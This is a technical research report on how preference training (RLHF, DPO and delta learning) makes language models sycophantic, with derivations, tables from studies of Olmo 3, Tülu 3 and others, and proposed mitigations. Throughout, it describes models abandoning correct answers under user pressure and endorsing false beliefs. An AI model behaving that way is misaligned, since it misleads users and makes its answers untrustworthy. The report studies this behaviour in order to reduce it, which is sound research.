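Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the model's predicted win rates for mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is five percentage points, about the size of the errors in the earlier example of pooled annotators, the theorem guarantees a positive gap only when agreement wins more than about 64% of the votes. The limit is loose, so a smaller majority may well produce a positive gap too.

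### The same bias in DPO

DPO's population optimum is the policy in the covariance theorem, so every result above applies to DPO, except that the bias is in the implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. Holliday and colleagues also prove that DPO is monotonic at every β, meaning that an answer, including one that agrees with the user, never loses probability because annotators rank it higher.

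If a reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. At β = 0.1, labels that favour agreement 60% of the time multiply those odds by 58, as in the earlier two-answer example, which raises them to 14.4. The optimal policy therefore agrees 94% of the time.

The outcome depends heavily on β and on how firmly the reference policy already holds the correct view:

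| Reference policy agrees | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.22% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 5% | 7% | 11% | 75% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

Shapira and colleagues remark that amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. But the table shows that a base policy that agrees one time in a hundred is not confident enough, since its optimum at β = 0.1 agrees more than a third of the time. For the optimum to agree only rarely, the base policy's odds against agreement must be much larger than the multiplier of 58.

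The relevant probability here is the total for all agreeing answers. A language model may give each agreeing answer a probability of only a few in a million and still agree 20% of the time. Very large reference odds between individual answers kept most of Holliday and colleagues' optimal policies near their starting points, but they therefore provide less protection against a shift from one kind of answer to another.

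The size of the majority matters as much as β. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 36% of the time when 52% of labels favour agreement, and 65% of the time when 55% do. As before, these figures show how strongly the labels push the policy towards agreement, but they don't predict the outcome of a real training run.

### What reward models prefer

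Shapira and colleagues tested how often learned rewards favour agreement with a mistake. They used factual and reasoning questions with known answers, and the user pressured the model by either suggesting an answer or asking if it was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

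The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher for the "are you sure" challenges. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

Some of this tilt may come from style. The two sets of instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives encouraging prose higher scores would seem to favour agreement. Also, not every prompt contains a real mistake. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

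They next checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for reward without any training. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, the rate of sycophantic answers rose with N, and on the other prompts it fell, as the theory predicts. The tilt was measured on answers from a different language model, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one set of answers. Across all prompts, an existing checkpoint trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

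None of these experiments trained a model with DPO, so applying their results to DPO relies on the shared formula and on Holliday and colleagues' demonstration that DPO can reach that optimum under favourable settings.

PPO increased sycophancy overall even though the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Other features of the PPO run could explain this, but so could a low starting rate of agreement. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time on every prompt. On 35% of prompts, 60% of votes favour agreement, and on the rest, 60% favour correction, so agreement gets only 47% of the votes overall. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 94% of the time on the first group of prompts and 0.4% of the time on the others, which averages 33%. The average rises because a rate that starts at 20% has much more room to rise than to fall.

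This requires a network that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A network that learned a single score gap for both would fit the 47% average and agree only 7% of the time. So whether a given set of labels makes a model more sycophantic can depend on how the model generalises, which is not part of the theory.

### How much human labels favour agreement

The early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which used features of the answers in a regression to predict which ones people preferred in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features.

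No single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. But at β = 0.1, a 56% to 44% preference for agreement multiplies the odds of agreeing by 11 at the optimum, so a policy that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 74% of the time.

Later studies separated kinds of agreement that the regression had lumped together. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. The labels in this sample therefore mostly favoured warmth, whereas Shapira and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean something closer to accepting a questionable premise.

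*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, run at Meta. The researchers used a language model to grade answers in three datasets of human choices: Anthropic's dialogue data (HH-RLHF), votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. The model rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set of 299 answers, its ratings matched the majority view of human graders 92% of the time.

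People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this was harmless, since people reasonably prefer an answer that confirms a true claim. For inappropriate agreement, where the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, the gaps were smaller, at 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

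Those last gaps look smaller than they are, because the denominator includes every pair in which both answers, or neither, agreed inappropriately. Such pairs made up 80–87% of the data, and they can't show whether annotators prefer agreement to correction. Among the pairs that can, the share of wins for inappropriate agreement follows from the published percentages:

| Dataset | Gap over all pairs | Wins for inappropriate agreement where only one answer shows it | Optimum at β = 0.1, starting from 20% |
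|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +2.3 points | 58% | 86% |
| Chatbot Arena | +2.0 points | 55% | 68% |
| Community Alignment | +0.1 points | 50% | 23% |

The last column is calculated as if the pooled vote applied to every prompt, and the winning answers may also have been better in other ways. Still, two of the three datasets contain a bias large enough to matter at a low β.

The averages also combine topics with very different results. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, voters favoured agreement more when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

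Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to another risk, which arises even when the labels are correct. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are true, annotators will rightly prefer answers that agree, and a model may learn that agreement itself earns reward. They audited the labels without training a model on them, so this effect is still a guess.

### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would prefer agreement to accuracy. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that looks right.

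Raters who label answers to their own prompts probably hold any false beliefs those prompts contain, so their labels should favour agreement more than an independent rater's would. Shapira and colleagues expect such labels to produce more sycophantic rewards and policies. Using independent raters would reduce the problem but not remove it, because they are likely to share some common misconceptions.

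The Meta audit fits this conjecture only loosely. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and their labels favoured inappropriate agreement more than those in Community Alignment. But the gap was about as large for HH-RLHF, where, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. These crowdworkers may not have shared the user's beliefs, so their choices may reflect a liking for supportive answers. The datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions. Neither group of researchers ran a proper test, in which the person who wrote a prompt and an independent rater would both label the same pair of answers.

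Asking raters what they value may not reveal the bias. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that what people say they want from AI can differ from what they prefer when they use it.

Working conditions might also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress changes what raters reward, whether or not an answer agrees with anyone. They have no data yet, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators who review harmful material, not from people who rank answers. They also point out that collecting more labels averages out errors when raters err independently and in random directions, but only makes the biased score more precise when conditions push most raters in the same direction. This applies to agreement bias too.

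### What preference training adds in practice

If labels favour agreement, models should become more sycophantic during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three families of open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 use DPO, and SmolLM3 uses a variant called APO. The table gives sycophancy scores before and after that stage:

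| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning had already brought every model to at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

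That is a serious objection to the popular account, in which human feedback makes models sycophantic, but a weaker one to the theory. Shapira and colleagues' theorems describe how far a policy moves from its reference, whatever made the reference sycophantic. A model that already sides with the user 85% of the time also can't rise by many percentage points, though Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% doubles the odds. As expected, the answers labelled as preferred in all three families activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. But the effect on behaviour was small and inconsistent, far from the 94% in the worked example.

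Preference training could also have contributed indirectly, because much of the supervised data came from frontier models that had themselves been preference-trained. Yang, Zehr and colleagues couldn't trace what those models had passed on.

Biased labels can't explain why DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examined the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO data in which exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise. The labels favoured that answer in only 10.6% of these pairs, yet DPO made the model more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

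## Sycophancy passed on by the models that wrote the training data

Olmo 3 seems to have picked up this behaviour from the models that wrote its training answers. In about half of its DPO pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model gives in to objections far more often. Blank, Ying and colleagues argue in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO taught Olmo 3 this difference, even though almost none of the answers show a model giving in.

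### Measuring how often a model gives in

Their test is a two-turn conversation. A user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the model answers correctly. The user then objects, and the model must reply with a single letter. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Some appeal to an expert or a textbook, but none gives an alternative answer. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones, averaged over the objections.

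The study tested every model on the same 1,000 questions, drawn from the 1,032 that all 49 models answered correctly, so differences in knowledge can't distort the comparison. But questions that even a 0.6-billion-parameter model answers correctly are easy, so the test covers only cases in which a model has little reason to be uncertain.

After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed 12.5% of its answers when it met an objection. This rose to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. After DPO, the model changed 92% of its answers in response to one wording of the objection and none in response to another.

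### A strong teacher and a weak one

Most of the data for this DPO stage came from two methods. For about 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. Another 125,000 pairs came from delta learning, which Ettinger and colleagues also used for Olmo 3's reasoning version. In these pairs, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer, and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer.

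Researchers call the models that write the training data "teachers" and the model trained on it the "student". According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a student can learn from the difference between two teachers' answers even when the preferred answers are weak, so it can end up giving better answers than the ones it trained on.

Sycophancy can grow in the same way. On the two-turn test, Qwen3-32B, the strong teacher, changes 13.6% of its correct answers, about as many as Olmo 3 did before DPO, so imitating it should have made little difference. But it is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the weak teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, which changes only 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues ran DPO on the delta learning pairs alone, the student's rate rose to 38.1%, nearly three times the strong teacher's. The GPT-judged pairs alone raised it to 21.1%.

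### Why DPO learns the ratio between the teachers

DPO fits scores that predict which answer in a pair has the "preferred" label. In delta learning, this means predicting which teacher wrote which answer. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the strong teacher writes answer $y$ to a given prompt, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the weak teacher does. If one of the answers $y$ and $y'$ came from each teacher, the probability that $y$ is the preferred one is

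$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y') + p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} - \log\frac{p_C(y')}{p_R(y')}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$ as the score of each answer. Delta learning labels therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, whatever the two teachers are like. At the population optimum, DPO's implicit reward equals this log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt, and the policy is

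$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A habit that both teachers show equally often has a ratio of one and gets no boost. If the strong teacher shows a habit 2% of the time and the weak one 0.1% of the time, the habit gets a 20-fold boost at β = 1, even though it is rare in both. The student can therefore show the habit more often than either teacher.

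If changing the answer and keeping it are the only possible replies, the formula for the two Qwen models at β = 1 multiplies the student's odds of giving in by about 26. That would raise Olmo 3's rate from 12.5% to 79%. The measured rate of 38.1% is well below that, as is usual for a real run.

This calculation applies the formula to conversations in which the user objects, but the derivation holds only for prompts in the dataset, and hardly any of those include an objection. Blank and colleagues use the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates in place of the ratio of their answer probabilities. That works only if what the student learns on ordinary prompts carries over to conversations with pushback, which has to be checked by experiment.

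### Changing the teachers

They therefore trained 15 more students from the same starting checkpoint and prompts, changing only which models supplied the preferred and rejected answers. The nine teachers came from the Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Llama 3 families, and both teachers in a pair always belonged to the same family. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates predicted the student's rate with an R² of 0.76, which means that it accounted for about three quarters of the variation. The table shows some of the pairs:

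| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Teachers' own rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Olmo 2 32B | Olmo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Olmo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |

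The first two rows come from the same prompts and answers with the labels reversed. (The study gives 35% for the original labels in its text but 38.1% in its results table.) Since nothing else changed, the direction of the contrast must have driven the student's rate up or down. But even with the labels reversed, the student still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer. Its accuracy on MMLU also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because its answers became so wordy that many hit the length limit before giving an answer letter.

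The R² of 0.76 overstates the evidence for the log-ratio as a general predictor. Six of the 16 pairs, counting the original, include Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate produces extreme ratios. For the other ten, the R² calculated from the published rates is only about 0.2.

The relative size of the teachers explains the results at least as well as the log-ratio in two of the families. In all 14 Qwen3 and Llama pairs, the student became more sycophantic when the larger teacher wrote the preferred answers and less sycophantic when the smaller one did. This was true even of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, where the larger model is slightly less sycophantic. Only the Olmo 2 pairs can clearly separate the two explanations, because their smaller model is much more sycophantic. Their results support the log-ratio, but the two students differ by just six percentage points.

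So the student may be learning to resemble a larger model in general, including its tendency to give in. Better instruction following could also contribute, since several of the objections are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately." The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

### Why biased labels don't explain it

The mechanism from the previous section would be enough to explain the sycophancy if the labels had rewarded agreement. Blank and colleagues checked whether they did by having a language model rate how far each answer in Olmo 3's 259,786 pairs endorsed the user's stance, without showing it which answer had been preferred. Agreement was rare, and its rate was similar in preferred answers (5.9%) and rejected ones (6.4%).

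Whether the agreeing answer was preferred also depended on whether the user was right. When only one answer endorsed the user's stance, it won 87.3% of the time if the stance was true, compared with the 10.6% noted earlier for false stances. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore pushes the model towards correcting the user when the premise is false. The data also don't fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' conjecture that a model might learn to agree because the users in its data are mostly right. The user's stance was false in 8,788 pairs and true in 5,650, and across all the pairs in which only one answer agreed, the agreeing answer won 34% of the time.

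The student also could not simply have copied examples of giving in to users. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn, and a search of those found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In all 11, both answers comply with the user, and the preferred one is just better written.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire later repeated the audit in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). Their judge marked less than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones.

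### A signal spread across the whole dataset

A judge might miss a subtle pattern that the student can still detect, so Blank and colleagues looked for influential pairs using the model's internal activations. They measured how DPO changed Olmo 3's activations on the test questions, on average, then removed the training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the most similar direction. In the work that introduced this method, removing 30,000 pairs eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing 60,000 had little effect.

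Fel and colleagues tried the same thing with a different internal measure of sycophancy and got a small but statistically significant reduction after removing 30,000 pairs. The words that activated their measure most strongly were similar to those that activated a random direction, so even this partial success doesn't show where the signal is.

Another experiment was meant to concentrate the signal instead of removing it, using the 25,000 delta learning pairs in which an instruction to yield to social pressure most favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. With Olmo 3's training settings, a student trained on these pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. More aggressive settings produced a difference of less than three percentage points. The same selection method worked on an older dataset, Tülu 2.5, which suggests that the method is sound and that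 delta learning data have no especially sycophantic subset.

The amount of data mattered more than the choice of pairs. Random subsets of the delta learning data gave these rates:

| Pairs used for DPO | Rate of sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Matching the official DPO checkpoint took about 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the full dataset. This helps explain why filtering failed. Unless a filter removes most of the signal, the remaining pairs are enough to reproduce the effect.

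Blank and colleagues may go too far when they conclude, from sycophancy growing alongside preference learning, that it is a feature of the method and not a side effect. Fel and colleagues added a penalty during DPO that kept the 7B model's sycophancy near its starting level while preserving most of the benchmark gains from the same data. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. A student can apparently learn most of what the preference pairs teach without becoming much more sycophantic.

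### The contrast matters more than the logistic formula

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised Olmo 3's rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, even though the learning rate was five times as high. Imitation therefore accounts for some of the effect, but most of it also requires the rejected answers.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on DPO's particular loss. Blank and colleagues trained the same checkpoint with six other objectives that use preferred and rejected answers: KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO. The resulting rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%, all above DPO's 31.6%. Some of these figures are less reliable, because nearly half of the second replies from one APO model and 27% of those from the IPO model contained no readable letter.

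These objectives differ in whether they use a reference policy and whether they need matched pairs, but most still contain a sigmoid. The squared loss usually called IPO departs most clearly from the logistic formula, but the study cites a different method with the same initials, so there is some doubt about which one that run tested. The experiments are good evidence that the contrast matters, but weaker evidence that the logistic formula doesn't.

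The derivation shows that delta learning labels already fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a more flexible preference model would have no error to correct and would learn the same log-ratio. The problem is that developers want the score to measure an answer's quality, but here it measures how much more likely the strong teacher was than the weak one to write that answer. Every difference between the teachers affects the score, including differences nobody wanted the student to learn.

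### Sycophancy before and after DPO in other tests

Tülu 3 shows that DPO needn't increase sycophancy. Its developers used a GPT judge to choose between answers from many models, including the student itself, and the official DPO stage lowered the rate slightly. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, and the rate more than doubled. The table also includes six extra objections in which the user names a specific wrong answer:

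| DPO run | User names no answer | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, official data | 12.5% → 31.6% | 97.5% → 96.7% |
| Olmo 3, delta learning only | 12.5% → 38.1% | 97.5% → 98.7% |
| Tülu 3, official data | 11.4% → 7.0% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, delta learning | 11.4% → 27.0% | 71.4% → 59.7% |

The results differ when the user names a wrong answer. Olmo 3 accepted that answer nearly every time even before DPO, so it had little room to get worse. Tülu 3 had more room, but delta learning made it less likely to accept the user's wrong answer, even though it became more likely to abandon its own answer when the user objected without naming another. The harm that Blank and colleagues measured is real, but it doesn't extend to sycophancy in general.

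This probably explains an apparent conflict with Yang, Zehr and colleagues, who found that Olmo 3's DPO stage raised the rate of abandoned correct answers by only 3.3 percentage points. All of their rebuttals include the answer the model is supposed to give, some with an invented citation. The right-hand column of the table covers similar rebuttals, and Olmo 3's rate barely changed there. Both studies found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage reduced this kind of sycophancy.

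*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared models on questions where they were equally confident in their first answer. Without this control, a model can look resistant to pressure merely because it is more confident. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO lowered the rate. In Olmo 2, the rate rose at every stage, including DPO, even though the model was becoming more confident. Olmo 2 predates delta learning, so other kinds of preference data can have a similar effect.

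The result for Olmo 3 was different on moral questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a first verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user push back. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so Huang and Cai took the rate at which the model changed the verdict after pushback and subtracted the rate after a neutral remark. On this measure, Olmo 3's ordinary chat version gave in less than its pretrained base model and the reasoning version gave in more, but neither differed from the base model by more than about 15 percentage points.

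These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO. But the neutral remark is a control that Blank and colleagues lack. Some answers in their test may have changed because the question was asked again. That can't explain all the changes, because one of their 11 objections changed no answers either before or after DPO.

Huang and Cai also found that DPO can change which questions a model gives in on even when the average moves little. They tried to predict how strongly pressure would sway the final chat version of Olmo 3 on each question. Adding the supervised checkpoint's results to a forecast based on the final model's behaviour without pressure removed 53% of the remaining error, while adding the DPO checkpoint's results instead removed 92%. An average that barely changes after DPO can therefore hide new weaknesses on particular questions.

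### Whether a separate reward model would do the same

None of these studies trained a separate reward model on Olmo 3's pairs and then optimised a policy against it. In theory, this would not help, because the best-fitting reward for delta learning labels is the same log-ratio, and RLHF with that reward has the same optimal policy as DPO. In practice, the reward model would have to score replies to objections, which are rare in its training data, and it might not extend the teachers' differences to those replies in the same way as DPO.

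The available results on reward-based training do not show whether models pass on sycophancy through the training data they write. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran 40 reinforcement learning experiments in which the reward either emphasised or suppressed a particular value. Of the 20 models trained to emphasise a value, 19 scored higher for sycophancy than a neutral baseline, and all 20 trained to suppress one scored lower, though most of the individual differences were within the margin of error. The target of the reward clearly matters, but there is no equivalent experiment with DPO.

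Olmo 3's last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, offers another partial comparison. The rate in Blank and colleagues' test hardly changed during this stage. But on the opinion test used by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, agreement with the user rose by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 during DPO. Evidently, reinforcement learning without preference labels can also make a model more agreeable.

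## Reducing sycophancy in DPO training

Biased labels and mismatched teachers may need different remedies. Developers can change the training pairs, which requires no new algorithm, or change the loss or the training method.

### Choosing raters and teachers

Shapira and colleagues expect less bias from raters who did not write the prompt, but they have not measured how much less. Such raters should help much more with rare mistakes than with common ones. Suppose raters who share the user's misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 40% of the time. If users rate answers to their own mistaken prompts, they choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time. If independent raters do the rating and 10% of them share the misconception, they choose it 44% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy's rate of agreement falls to 2%, from 20% in the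 reference model. If 30% share the misconception, they choose the agreeing answer 52% of the time, and the optimal policy's rate rises to 36%.

When the labels record which model wrote each answer, the results of Blank and colleagues suggest using two teachers that give in about equally often. But similar rates on one test evidently don't make the contrast between the teachers' answers neutral, because the student's sycophancy rate still depended heavily on which of two closely matched models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, wrote the preferred answers. Training a trial student and measuring its sycophancy would be safer, but the trial can't be small, because training on 10,000 of the original pairs raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

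Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a large pool of models' answers raised the student's rate about a third as much as pairs from two fixed teachers. Blank and colleagues think that a mixture of models is less likely to produce an extremely sycophantic set of preferred answers. They suspect that the rate still rose because larger models write more of the winning answers and also tend to be more sycophantic. The two datasets also differ in their labelling method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the size of the pool contributed.

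### Training on corrections

A more direct approach is to add pairs in which the user is wrong and the preferred answer corrects the mistake. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ran DPO at β = 0.1 on 1,000 pairs built from trivia questions. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. These are large effects for so little data, although the test covered only single-turn conversations.

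Such pairs can also teach a model to be stubborn. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this with two kinds of second turn. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note containing evidence for the right one. The model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

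They trained four models with DPO on pairs that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and also on a mixture that included pairs rewarding a change of answer when evidence arrived. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points:

| Questions | Pressure pairs only: gives in | Pressure pairs only: accepts evidence | Both kinds of pair: gives in | Both kinds of pair: accepts evidence |
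|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact verification (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact verification, the model became better at resisting empty objections but far worse at accepting evidence. On the mathematical questions, the loss grew from 18.3 to 53.2 points when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion.

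The Bradley-Terry fit explains this side effect. In the pressure pairs, the preferred answer is always accurate and always repeats the model's earlier answer. Both properties predict the label perfectly, so the data don't determine which one DPO rewards. In the mixture, accuracy and repetition no longer always occur together, and training on it improved both behaviours on three of the four datasets.

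The mixture was less successful with other models, failing to improve both behaviours on two datasets for Llama-3.2-3B and on three for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 gave in only 17% of the time before training, and training on the pressure pairs alone made it give in more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) drive both giving in and accepting evidence, which may be why it is hard to change one through training without changing the other.

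Correction pairs can also come from the model's own answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used this method for its DPO baseline. The model answered each question twice, once with a clean prompt and once with misleading material added. DPO then trained the model on the misleading prompt, with the clean prompt's answer as the preferred response and the other as the rejected one.

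This has the same form as training on two teachers, except that one model plays both parts. If the labels simply record which prompt produced each answer, the derivation for two teachers gives the population optimum:

$$\pi(y|x_{\text{biased}}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x_{\text{biased}})\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x_{\text{clean}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x_{\text{biased}})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the biased terms cancel, and the model answers as if the user had suggested nothing. At a lower β it overcorrects. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 70% of the time without a suggestion and 90% of the time when the user suggests it. If the training data include prompts like this, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives that answer about once in 80,000 tries, because it has learned to avoid whatever the user proposes. Real runs stop far short of this optimum, but training for too long would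 push the model towards contradicting users who are right. Restricting the data to wrong suggestions removes the direct pressure to reject correct ones, though the model may still generalise from wrong suggestions to correct ones.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues leave the labels unchanged and correct the reward. They require that, on any prompt with a false stance, the trained policy agrees with that stance no more often than the reference policy does. Of the many policies that satisfy this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum, to keep as much as possible of what was learned from the labels.

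The solution follows from the earlier odds formula, in which RLHF multiplies the odds of agreeing by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average $e^{r/\beta}$ for agreeing answers to that for correcting ones. Where this ratio is above one, the constrained policy has to divide the odds by the same amount. The cheapest way to do so is to scale down all agreeing answers by one factor, because changing their probabilities relative to each other would add divergence without reducing agreement. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides the odds by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. Setting this equal to $m_1/m_0$ gives the smallest sufficient penalty:

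$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda^*(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

As before, $A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. The penalty applies only to prompts where the user is wrong.

In the earlier example, a 60% vote for agreement at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, raising the rate from 20% to 94%. The formula gives λ = 0.1 × log 58 ≈ 0.405, which divides the odds by 58 and returns the rate to 20%.

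The constraint prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce sycophancy already present in the reference policy. If the reference policy agrees 85% of the time, the trained policy would too. A larger penalty can lower the rate, and in the example λ = 0.56 would bring it down to 5%.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average agreement rate constant, though the rate can still vary widely between prompts. In the earlier example, where votes favoured agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest, a shared penalty of 0.24 keeps the average at 20%, but the policy agrees 57% of the time on the first group and almost never on the second.

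The mitigation in their paper is theoretical. They did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

### The same penalty in DPO

Shapira and colleagues give the penalty for RLHF, where it is subtracted from the reward. The DPO version below is a derivation original to this report, and no experiment supports it yet.

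The aim is a policy that is optimal for the corrected reward, $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda A(x,y))/\beta}$, although the labels still reflect the uncorrected reward $r$. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \lambda A(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

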